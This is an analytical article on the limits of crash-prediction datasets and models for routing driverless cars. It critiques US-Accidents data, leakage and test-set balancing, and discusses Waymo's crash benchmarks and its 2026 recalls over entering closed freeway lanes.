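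Traffic feeds exist to warn drivers of delays, so a crash that blocks no lane may never appear in them. For Ohio, US-Accidents has at most about an eighth as many crashes as the police recorded. The Ohio police reports that Skaug and Nojoumian used average about 22,600 crashes a month, or 860,000 in 38 months. Ohio has fewer records in US-Accidents than New York, which ranks fifth among the states with 106,000.

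The two feeds also barely overlap. Moosavi and colleagues counted two reports as one accident if they were within 250 meters and 10 minutes of each other, and found only 24,612 matches. By that count, MapQuest had less than 5% of the accidents that Bing reported. Either each feed misses most accidents, or many accidents are in the dataset twice because the feeds listed different times or places for them. Bing reported more accidents on high-speed roads and MapQuest more near intersections, so the places a model rates as dangerous would depend on which feed it was trained on.

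*Graph Neural Networks for Road Safety Modeling* (2023) uses official state reports instead of US-Accidents to make sure its analysis is valid. It combines over 9 million crash records from eight states with counts of traffic on the roads. A planner needs these counts to work out the risk per vehicle, and US-Accidents lacks them.

The "severity" field in US-Accidents measures the delay to traffic, not injuries, on a scale from 1 to 4. In *The Weather Paradox*, Bellec, Kaman and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500,000 of the records to predict this field. The model was right 78.2% of the time, but always answering "2" would have been right 79.6% of the time. Some loss of accuracy was expected because they weighted the training toward the rarer levels, but the model still identified only 13% of level 4 accidents. Bellec and colleagues suggest that fatal accidents depend on factors missing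 from the data, such as drunk driving. But level 4 means a long delay, so a fatal crash on an empty road at night could have a lower level.

They also found wind speeds of 822.8 mph and a temperature of −77.8°F in New York City, and more than a quarter of the records had no precipitation figure. Their finding that rain hardly helps to predict severity is therefore weak evidence about how badly people are hurt in wet-weather crashes, and no evidence about how often such crashes happen.

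### A crash somewhere in the next 15 minutes

The 2019 model, Deep Accident Prediction, divides a city into squares 5 kilometers on a side and predicts whether the feeds will report at least one accident in a square during the next 15 minutes. A recurrent neural network, which processes data in order, takes in the traffic events, weather and time of day for the previous two hours. Other parts of the model use the square's map features and the wording of its traffic reports from the year before. The model also learns numbers for each square that capture other local differences.

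A crash forecast that covers 25 square kilometers can help a fleet identify when a district is dangerous, but it is too coarse to help a car choose between two parallel roads.

Moosavi and colleagues trained the model on ten weeks of data from six cities in the summer of 2018 and tested it on the following two weeks. They measured its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. For accidents, the model's score ranged from 0.50 in Dallas to 0.65 in Atlanta. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored between 0.30 and 0.58 across the six cities.

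However, they had kept all the intervals with accidents but only 2% of those without. In Los Angeles, this left 7,974 intervals with accidents and 29,020 without, and the model's F1 score was 0.56. Suppose its precision and recall were both 56%. For every 1,000 intervals with accidents, it would detect 560 and raise 440 false alarms. Putting back the missing 98% of accident-free intervals would multiply the same model's false alarms by 50, to 22,000. Its precision would fall to 2.5% and its F1 score to about 0.05.

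*ALCo-FM* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath, 2025) reports a much higher score for a newer model based on the same dataset, with an F1 of 0.92 across 1,771 hexagonal areas of about 5 square kilometers each in 15 cities. Its accuracy, precision and recall figures are consistent with each other only if roughly 37% of the test examples contained an accident. But even if all 7.7 million accidents then in US-Accidents had happened in those hexagons, only about 7% of the hours there would have had one. Accidents must therefore have been far more common in the test data than on the road.

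The model's calibration error of 0.04 comes from the same tests. Where 1% of hours have an accident, an error of four percentage points would be four times the risk itself. The researchers also kept only the cities with the fewest missing values and dropped hexagons with few or incomplete records, so the scores come from the best-documented places.

### One correct alarm in 3,800

The same arithmetic applies to Krumm and Horvitz's Minneapolis classifier, which caught 77.5% of the crashes in its balanced test data and raised false alarms for 20.6% of the rest. With the city's 0.7 crashes an hour and an assumed 10,000 road segments, the alarms in an average hour would be:

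correct alarms = 0.775 × 0.7 = 0.54

false alarms = 0.206 × 9,999.3 = 2,060

Only about 1 in 3,800 alarms would be correct, yet a fleet that avoided every flagged segment would keep its cars out of a fifth of the city at any time.

But a route planner doesn't need reliable crash warnings as long as it estimates relative risks correctly. Suppose one road has a crash risk of 2 in a million per trip and another has a risk of 4 in a million. A crash warning for either road would almost always be false, yet a car that always took the first road would have half the crash risk of one that always took the second.

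In Minneapolis, an alarm on a road segment multiplies the odds of a crash there by 77.5/20.6, or 3.8, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by 22.5/79.4, or 0.28. A segment with an alarm is therefore about 13 times as likely to have a crash as one without. But if segments with alarms also carry 13 times as much traffic, the risk to each car is the same on both.

The predicted relative risks also have to be right for roads a car could choose between at the same moment. A high overall score doesn't guarantee that. A better test would compare pairs of alternative routes at the same hour and check whether the route with the lower predicted risk later had fewer crashes per vehicle.

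### Information from the wrong side of the crash

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines data leakage as developing a model with information that would not be available when it makes a real prediction. A random split between training and test data is a common cause. If an ice storm causes 50 crashes in one morning, a random split might put 40 of them in the training data and 10 in the test data. The model can learn that the morning's combination of temperature, pressure and wind goes with crashes, then use that pattern to predict the other 10. When the model has to predict crashes in a new storm, it won't have examples from that storm to learn from.

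*RainCheck* (2026) measured this effect for rainfall in Bangladesh. A model given only the station and the date had an R² of 0.19 with a random split, 0.08 when tested on later years, and about zero when tested on stations absent from its training data. To find the cause, the researchers took a similar model that also scored 0.08 on later years and gave it the rainfall at all the other stations on the day it was predicting. Its R² rose to 0.37. A random split provides some of this information, because the training data includes rainfall at other stations on the same day. The drop in score may be larger or smaller for crashes, but the same storms and traffic jams also affect crashes on nearby roads.

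Another kind of leakage comes from details recorded after the crash. Each record in US-Accidents includes the time the disruption ended and the length of road affected. Severity measures delay, so the end time is closely related to the severity a model is trying to predict. If a crash at 8:00 blocks the road until 10:30, that end time isn't available for a prediction made at 8:00.

A late report can have the same effect even if every input comes from before the recorded time of the crash. Suppose two cars collide at 4:58, a feed shows congestion at 4:59, and the accident appears at 5:03. The data then show congestion in one 15-minute interval and an accident in the next. A model that uses the congestion to predict the accident is only detecting the queue that the crash caused. Weather data can leak information too, because Moosavi and colleagues used the observation closest in time to each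 accident, which may have been made afterward.

Finally, the number of recorded crashes can change between versions of US-Accidents without any change on the roads. OpenML, a dataset-sharing site, describes a version with 4.2 million records up to December 2020. The version on Hugging Face, a similar site, runs a year longer but has only 2.8 million. *US Accidents Dataset* (Moosavi, Samavatian and colleagues, 2025) lists about 6.2 million for 2016 to 2021. The last two versions cover the same years, but a researcher who trained a model on the smaller one would find crashes more than twice as common in the larger.

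The missing records could distort the ranking of roads because they are probably not spread evenly. Bellec and colleagues warn that traffic monitoring is uneven and may underrepresent remote or poorer areas. Suppose a highway has 100 crashes and a feed records 80% of them, while a street with the same length and traffic has 120 crashes and the feed records 20%. The dataset would show 80 crashes on the highway and 24 on the street, so a planner would choose the street, even though it is more dangerous. Police reports, besides having the location errors found in Ohio, miss 30–40% of minor or injury-free crashes, according to a figure cited in *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025).

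### Moving a model to another city or year

A model that has learned patterns specific to one city's drivers or reporting system should do worse elsewhere. In *Ozone*, a paper describing a shared platform for transportation research, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone moving a model to another city must first check that its inputs mean the same thing in both cities.

Guha Neogi and colleagues found that their model's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.92 in the original 15 cities to between 0.89 and 0.90 in Columbus, Portland and Oklahoma City. But they first retrained its last layers on data from each new city, so the result doesn't show how well the model would do in a city with no crash records. The scores also come from test data in which accidents were heavily overrepresented.

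Related prediction tasks suggest what else can go wrong. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tested models that predict how drivers move around a crash site. In another city, an established model's error rose by 17% for predictions one second ahead and by 21% for predictions five seconds ahead. *HERMES* (2026) applied a near-miss predictor trained in San Marcos to intersection traffic in Coldwater, first without retraining and then with increasing amounts of local video. This design can show how much local data a new city needs. Near misses made up 9.2% of one part of the Coldwater data and 5.8% of another, so probabilities calibrated on the first part could be about 60% too high for the second, even though both come from the same city.

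Sometimes a model can't be used in a new place because that place doesn't record the same information. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) screened four states' crash files for fields that would reveal the outcome being predicted. After screening, Utah had 23 usable fields and Iowa had eight, so a model that used all of Utah's would lack at least 15 of its inputs in Iowa.

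There is less evidence on whether results carry over from one year to another. Moosavi and colleagues tested their model on the two weeks right after its training period, so the test didn't include a winter or the start of a new school year. The Hungarian study of slippery black spots compared two four-year periods and found that four of its six spots were still slippery in the second. This is encouraging for predicting dangers built into the road, but the study didn't measure how quickly an hourly crash forecast goes out of date.

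### VehiCast and simulated drivers

Many studies combine real and simulated data, and it isn't always obvious which a result depends on. For example, VehiCast, a system published in 2025 for forecasting highway incidents, uses real traffic data from roadside detectors on Interstates 95, 75 and 595 in Florida. The test used 100,000 records from 2014.

In the VehiCast test, only the network of vehicles was simulated. VehiCast uses federated learning, in which groups of cars train copies of a model on their own data and share only the model's parameters with a server, which averages them and sends the result back. For the test, software divided the detector records among 15 simulated participants, so no real cars had to form groups or stay in radio contact.

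VehiCast's reported accuracy of 91% is the R² of its average speed estimates, not the share of incidents it predicts. One of the model's inputs is the average travel time through the same stretch of road. If cars take 30 seconds to cover half a mile, their speed is 60 mph, so a close fit is unsurprising. The researchers also had records of 14,803 accidents, but the published scores measure only speed, so they don't show whether VehiCast can predict an incident, in simulation or on the road.

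A full traffic simulator generates the movements of the vehicles too. It often uses a car-following model, which sets each driver's acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Simulated drivers who follow such a rule are never distracted, so they rarely crash. Researchers can add driver errors, but the crash rate then depends on the errors they choose.

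Li and colleagues point out that simulators usually vary such conditions independently, which makes dangerous combinations too rare. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million cases. But freezing fog both makes a road slippery and reduces visibility. If visibility is poor half the time when the road is slippery, the three coincide once in 20,000 cases, or 50 times as often. A simulator could match the real frequency of each condition and still almost never produce the crashes that fog causes.

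### Learning from crashes that almost happened

Despite these weaknesses, Li and colleagues argue that crash prediction must learn from simulated near-crashes, because real crashes are too few. They base the argument on Fisher information, which measures how much a set of data can reveal about an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, each of *n* trips has the same crash probability *p*, and the information is

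I(p) = n / (p(1 − p))

The smallest possible standard error for an unbiased estimate of *p* is 1/√I. When crashes are rare, this is about *p* divided by the square root of the expected number of crashes. With four expected crashes, the estimate is typically off by 50%. For an event that happens 400 times, the error is 5%.

Li and colleagues therefore propose starting from real traffic scenes and working out what could have happened if a detail had been slightly different. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second when its driver sees a stopped truck 30 meters ahead, and the car can brake at 6 meters per second squared. Braking takes 18.75 meters, which leaves 11.25 meters, or 0.75 seconds, for the driver to react. This driver reacts in 0.7 seconds and stops just in time. If 30% of drivers would have taken longer than 0.75 seconds, a model can count the scene as 0.3 of a crash instead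 of none.

The gain in precision doesn't remove the uncertainty about how often near-crashes turn into crashes. If only 10% of drivers would have reacted too late, rather than the assumed 30%, the scene should count as 0.1 of a crash, and every estimate based on the 30% figure is three times too high. Collecting more scenes would not correct this. The error matters less for ranking roads if it is the same everywhere, but drivers on a quiet country road may well react more slowly than drivers in a busy city.

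The choice of scenes can also be circular. Li and colleagues suggest adding near misses for which the model's own estimated crash probability exceeds a threshold. If the model's estimates for a blind junction were too low, near misses there would be left out, and the model would never learn from them. The proposal also includes checks against real crash rates, which could reveal such a gap if the junction's crashes are on record.

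Researchers need to test the idea on real crashes that were not used in training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NsBM-GAT*, used drones over three years to film 100 crashes at places in Nanjing, China, where vehicles merge or cross between lanes. They trained a model on the movements before crashes in merging areas and tested it on crashes in weaving areas, where entering and leaving traffic cross paths. In one example, the model issued a warning 1.9 seconds before impact.

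Researchers could train two versions of a model, one with simulated near-crashes and one without, and compare their warnings on the filmed crashes and on ordinary traffic at the same sites. But with only 100 crashes, predicting 80 instead of 75 could easily be chance. Crashes reconstructed from written reports, like those in Ozone, are more plentiful but make a weaker test. The reports don't record how the vehicles moved, so the reconstruction has to infer it, and a model could score well because it relies on the same assumptions.

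Warnings two seconds before a crash come too late to change the route. To help with route planning, simulated near-crashes would have to improve forecasts of how many crashes per vehicle each road will have in the next year. Ohio's police reports cover about 270,000 crashes a year, enough to compare such forecasts with the empirical Bayes estimates that engineers can already make from crash records and traffic counts.

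## Waymo: human crash records, driverless crashes and closed freeways

Nearly all the crash records behind these forecasts come from human drivers. A driverless car avoids some human errors but can make others that people rarely make, so a road that is dangerous for people may not be equally dangerous for the car. Waymo has the most data for checking this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and the company publishes its crash figures by city and crash type.

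### How human crash risk varies by place and hour

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, published in July 2026, summarizes two studies of human drivers. Both combine crash databases with detailed traffic volumes to calculate crash rates per mile. The first covers fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

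The second study covers the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and adds the hour and day of the week to the analysis. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 5 times the general average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours, so the general average hardly reflects them.

The comparison of road types is the most useful of these results for a route planner, which can choose between types of road but not between cities. By the Minneapolis detour rule, a human driver is less likely to have a fatal crash on the freeway route unless it is more than about 2.3 times as long as the surface route. But that figure is an average over 50 urban areas and can't show which of two neighboring streets is safer.

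The night figures show why human crash risk may not transfer to a driverless car. Waymo attributes the rise at night to fatigue, darkness and impaired driving. A driverless car doesn't get drunk or tired, so it should avoid the crashes that human drivers cause in that state, but drunk drivers can still hit it. An ordinary crash map counts a drunk driver hitting a tree the same as one hitting a taxi, although only the second crash helps much in estimating a driverless taxi's risk.

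### A fair benchmark for a fleet

These differences matter when a company compares its fleet with human drivers. Waymo estimates that the national average understates the fatal crash rate on Memphis streets by a factor of three and overstates Boston's by the same factor. Compared with the national average, a Memphis fleet that halved the local rate would still look 50% worse, while a Boston fleet no safer than local drivers would appear to have cut fatal crashes by two thirds.

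A fairer benchmark asks how many crashes human drivers would have had if they had driven the fleet's miles:

expected crashes = m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + m₃h₃ + …

Each *m* is the number of miles the fleet drove in one combination of place and time, and each *h* is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles overall and 16 per million between midnight and 4 a.m., when they drive 1.5% of their miles. Their rate for the rest of the day is then about 3.8. A fleet that drives exactly as well as people do, but drives 6% of its miles in those four hours, would have about 0.06 × 16 + 0.94 × 3.8, or 4.5, crashes per million miles. It would look about 14% worse than the average driver. This example is close to Waymo's situation, because the share of miles its fleet drives overnight is four times the human share.

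Using a benchmark matched by place, day and hour, Waymo found that its cars had been in 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have been. Just over half of the difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

According to Waymo's regularly updated safety page, its cars were in about 182 injury crashes through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected from the human benchmark. They were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected 58. The benchmark adjusts for place but not for time of day, because its mileage data are annual averages. Since the fleet drives so much at night, this probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

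The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, which the Minneapolis model did not distinguish. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashed, so comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

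Waymo did the analysis itself, but it relies on crash reports that federal rules require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police, and this adjustment clearly helps its results. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still large. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also down 82%, with no adjustment.

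The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, used its own standard, counting only crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million.

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways from the human benchmark and covers only cities that get no appreciable snow. An operator in Minneapolis could not assume an 82% reduction on icy roads.

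### The crashes that remain

If every kind of crash had fallen by 82%, a map of human crashes would still rank roads correctly for Waymo's cars. All the risks would shrink by the same factor. The reductions in injury crashes are far from equal:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
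| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Secondary crash, as Waymo classifies it | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Single-vehicle crashes, such as running off the road, have almost disappeared. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen by only about half and make up more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo lists by type, compared with 17% for human drivers.

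The 48% reduction in front-to-rear crashes may mean that Waymo's cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead but are still hit from behind about as often as other cars. An average driver is in the rear vehicle in about half of these crashes and in the front vehicle in the other half, so a car that avoided only the first kind would have 50% fewer. Waymo's table counts crashes regardless of fault and doesn't show which vehicle was behind, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a road's history of rear-end crashes is still useful to a driverless car, because the danger comes from the drivers following it, while the history of cars leaving the road on a bend is much less useful.

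### Two roads that change places

Take two invented roads with equal traffic. Market Street has many intersections. River Road has few, but its traffic constantly stops and starts. The table gives injury crashes per million miles and applies Waymo's reductions of 96% for intersection crashes and 48% for front-to-rear crashes:

| | Market Street | River Road |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, intersection crashes | 4.0 | 0.5 |
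| Human drivers, front-to-rear crashes | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Human drivers, total** | **5.0** | **3.0** |
| Driverless car, intersection crashes | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Driverless car, front-to-rear crashes | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| **Driverless car, total** | **0.68** | **1.32** |

A route planner using the human crash map would send the driverless car down River Road, where the car's risk is almost twice as high as on Market Street. Both roads are much safer for the driverless car than for a human driver, so the fleet's overall record could look excellent even if its planner kept choosing the riskier road.

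A planner can correct the map if the crash records show the type of collision, as the Georgia data did for rear-end and angle crashes. The planner multiplies the number of crashes of each type by the share that remains for the fleet, then adds the results, as in the table. This assumes that the reduction for each type is the same everywhere, which may not be true. A car might handle intersections with traffic lights far better than those where drivers have to negotiate who goes first. Severity could also change the answer, because a low-speed bump from behind usually does less harm than a collision from the side.

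Waymo's results by city suggest that something like this happens in practice. These are injury crashes per million miles, with the human rates already adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives:

| City or area | Human benchmark | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | −87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | −65% |
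| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | −71% |

San Francisco is 2.7 times as dangerous as Los Angeles for human drivers, but Waymo's cars have a higher crash rate in Los Angeles. That reversal could be due to chance, because the two Waymo rates are based on only about 55 and 58 crashes. Even so, Waymo's true rate in San Francisco is probably between half and slightly above its Los Angeles rate, so chance is unlikely to explain why Waymo's cars don't show the 2.7-fold gap.

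Part of the gap between the two cities' injury crash rates for human drivers may come from how readily people report injuries in each city. Airbag deployments don't depend on anyone reporting an injury. Human drivers in San Francisco have airbag crashes 1.6 times as often as those in Los Angeles, while the ratio for Waymo is 1.1. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The city figures are therefore a good reason to test a map of human crashes before using it for a driverless fleet, but they don't prove that the map ranks streets wrongly.

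### Comparing crash sites

A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. In *Steering the Future*, a doctoral thesis at McMaster University in Canada, Alozi (2023) used NHTSA collision data to analyze driverless crashes by place and time. Alozi also identified near misses in recordings from driverless cars' sensors and used those near misses to estimate collision risk with extreme value theory, the method used in Athens.

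To test whether driverless cars crash where people do, researchers need the fleet's mileage in each place as well as its crash sites. Driverless taxis work mostly in dense districts with many passengers, where human drivers also have many crashes, so the crash sites could overlap simply because the taxis drive more there. Waymo publishes its mileage by location and the federal report number of every crash it counts, so outsiders can correct for this in its fleet.

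About 182 injury crashes are enough to test broadly whether Waymo's crashes follow the human pattern. Suppose some streets carry 1% of Waymo's miles but account for 10% of the crashes expected from human drivers. If the fleet's crashes followed the human pattern, about 18 of the 182 would have happened on those streets. If its risk per mile were the same everywhere, there would have been only about 2, which is easy to distinguish from 18.

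The 182 crashes are too few to rank individual streets, because they are spread over five large urban areas and most streets had none. Minor contacts are more common, and companies have to report them too, but in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Counting every reported collision equally could make a street where delivery vans scrape parked taxis seem more dangerous than one where a car gets hit at 40 mph.

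A driverless fleet's crash history can also go out of date faster than human crash records, because people's driving habits change slowly but a software update can change every car in the fleet within days. Crashes from before the update may then be a poor guide to where the cars will crash next, and engineers would need to start counting again when they most want to know whether the update worked.

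### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble on freeways, which look safe in human crash records. The company had begun offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. Cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones in one event on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed some of its operating procedures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way.

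Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update that improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

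Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that the problem came back, with eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure, which Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, places on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

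On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Tests with trained specialists can continue, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

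Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on November 6. The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and had no final fix on November 30. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. California's restriction will stay in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

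### Perception, planning or missing data

The fault could have been in the map, the information about closures, the cars' perception or their planning. Waymo said the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognize the closure signs, which suggests a perception failure. It said the cars in the Bay Area events in May failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

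The second cause is a planning failure. A car may have detected the cones and still driven between them because its software rated something else as worse. Suppose a planner of the kind described earlier gives a penalty of 50 for crossing a line of cones and 60 for staying close to a swerving truck. Even with perfect perception, it would choose the closed lane. A rule that discards every path into a closed lane would prevent this, but the car might then have no way to avoid the truck. Waymo's June update instead changed the priorities and slowed the cars down.

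The autumn incidents seem to involve the same two stages. In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes and links it to the federal recall filing.

The record of the spring incidents establishes failures of perception in Phoenix and of perception, planning or both in the Bay Area. A failure of closure data is plausible but unproven. Waymo did not blame the map or the closure data in its account, but it described the Phoenix zones as "pre-planned", so somebody knew about those closures in advance. Its June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better and keep cars from entering them. These changes suggest that Waymo could have made better use of advance information, but they don't show whether that information was missing, late, or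 available and unused.

### Closure data in route choice

No crash map would have shown the risk of these events. Human drivers have far fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so a planner that minimizes crash risk would tend to favor freeways. A map of Waymo's own crashes would not have shown the problem either, because the closed-lane incidents caused no crashes. Even with good crash forecasts, a route planner needs current information about the road as a separate input.

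The same is true of other temporary hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. A ten-year crash record would probably contain nothing about flooding that began that day.

Closure data can act as a second layer of protection. Suppose a fleet's routes cross 1,000 closures and the cars fail to recognize 5% of them, and so enter 50. If a closure feed lists 900 and the route planner avoids those, the cars meet only the other 100 and enter 5. The benefit is smaller if the cars are worse at recognizing the closures that the feed misses. These may be the ones that a crew set up at short notice, with an unusual arrangement of cones. If the cars failed to recognize 20% of them, they would enter 20.

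The feed also has to list closed lanes. In the Bay Area in May, the cars entered closed lanes from an adjacent lane, so the freeway itself may have been open. If it was, a feed that lists only closed roads would have left it on the route. A feed that lists closed lanes lets the operator either avoid the whole segment or warn the car to expect cones. Avoiding the segment is safer if the operator doubts that the car will recognize the cones, but an outdated entry would then send every trip on a needless detour, so the feed also needs to record or predict when the lane reopens.

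For now, Waymo is dealing with a fault in its driving software by restricting routes. Keeping cars off a whole class of road requires no forecast and works at once, even before engineers have found the cause. The risk comes when the company lets its cars use those roads again. In June, Waymo did so nine days after it began installing the new software, and similar incidents followed in the fall. In a comparable case reported by Claims Journal, NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

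The restriction also moves trips from freeways to surface streets, where human drivers have 2.3 times the rate of fatal crashes that they have on freeways. Whether the switch makes a Waymo passenger safer depends on the fleet's own crash rates on the two kinds of road. The closed-lane incidents aren't enough to tell, because calculating a rate also requires the number of freeway miles the cars had driven.

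## What a road trial would have to show

To find out whether changing a driverless car's route makes it safer, an operator would have to send cars on similar trips by different routes and count the crashes. This would take even a large fleet months or years. Quicker tests should come first, so that the operator can reject a bad model before using it to route cars.

### Later years and new places

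Engineers can start by freezing the model and testing it on data from a later year, then on data from a city it was not trained on. A model that passes only the first test has probably memorized the streets in its training data. That may be acceptable for a fleet that stays on those streets, but not for one about to expand to another city.

An Oregon pilot described by the National Academies shows why a good result in one region may not apply to another. The state treats street lighting as a risk factor, but had a record of highway lights only for the region around Portland. Researchers built a program that finds streetlights in road images and tested it on 70 miles of highway there. At least 98% of the lights it reported were real, and it found at least 90% of the real ones. It made mistakes in unusual scenes, such as steel bridges, that were missing from its training images. Other regions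 have no record to check the program against, so someone would have to go and count some lights there before a crash model could rely on the results.

Passing tests on data from later years and new places shows that the model ranks roads correctly for the drivers who already used them, but not what happens when cars switch to different roads.

### Calibration of the difference between routes

A route planner acts on the difference between two risks, so engineers should check the calibration of that difference as well as of each risk. Suppose a model predicts 9 crashes per million trips on one set of routes and 5 on the alternatives. Over 100 million later trips on each, drivers have 900 crashes on the first set and 700 on the second, or 9 and 7 per million. The average prediction of 7 is fairly close to the actual average of 8. But the alternatives save only 2 crashes per million trips, half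 the predicted 4, so a planner using the predicted saving would accept detours twice as long as the real saving justifies.

This check needs a lot of data. With 10 million trips on each set instead of 100 million, and the same crash rates, chance alone would leave the reduction in crashes between about −0.5 and 4.5 per million trips. Human drivers supply enough data but a driverless fleet doesn't, so at this stage the probabilities still describe human drivers.

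### Running silently beside the existing router

Next, the layer can run on live data and compute a route for every trip while the cars keep following the existing router. This tests the software under real conditions, including late messages and outages. It also shows how often the two routes differ, how many minutes the safer one adds and which streets it uses. If the routes differed on 40% of half a million weekly rides, engineers would have 800,000 pairs of routes after four weeks to examine for school zones, residential streets and left turns across traffic.

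Silent running cannot measure crash risk on the routes the cars didn't take. Comparing trips on which the existing router happened to pick the layer's route with trips on which it didn't could mix the effect of the route with the effect of the time of day. The two routers may choose the same route mostly late at night, when the freeway is both fastest and safest.

### Assigning trips at random

Random assignment removes that problem. When a passenger books a trip with two possible routes, the software picks one at random. The two groups of trips then have the same mix of cars, software, weather and hours, apart from chance differences.

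The operator should count each crash against the assigned route, even if the car had left it. A car that crashes while going around a closure on the safer route was there because the layer chose that route. The operator should also count crashes per trip rather than per mile, because a per-mile rate can make a long detour look safer than it is.

For two small crash risks p₁ and p₂, the number of trips needed in each group is about

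n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The first row below uses the average risks from the Minneapolis test. The second starts from the same risk but assumes a 10.8% reduction, the median fall in risk score on the Ohio commutes. The last two rows repeat these cases with every risk reduced by 82%, the difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and that of human drivers. The durations assume half a million rides a week, about what Waymo provides.

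| Risk on the existing route (per million trips) | Risk on the safer route (per million trips) | Trips per group (millions) | Crashes in both groups | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 77 | 23 weeks |
| 8.9 | 7.9 | 143 | 2,400 | 11 years |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 32 | 77 | 2.4 years |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 795 | 2,400 | 61 years |

The number of crashes needed to detect a reduction depends only on the size of the reduction. A safer fleet takes longer to have that many crashes, which makes it harder to show that its routes help. Waymo's cars had only about 182 injury crashes in their first 271 million driverless miles, and detecting a 10.8% reduction would take 13 times as many crashes.

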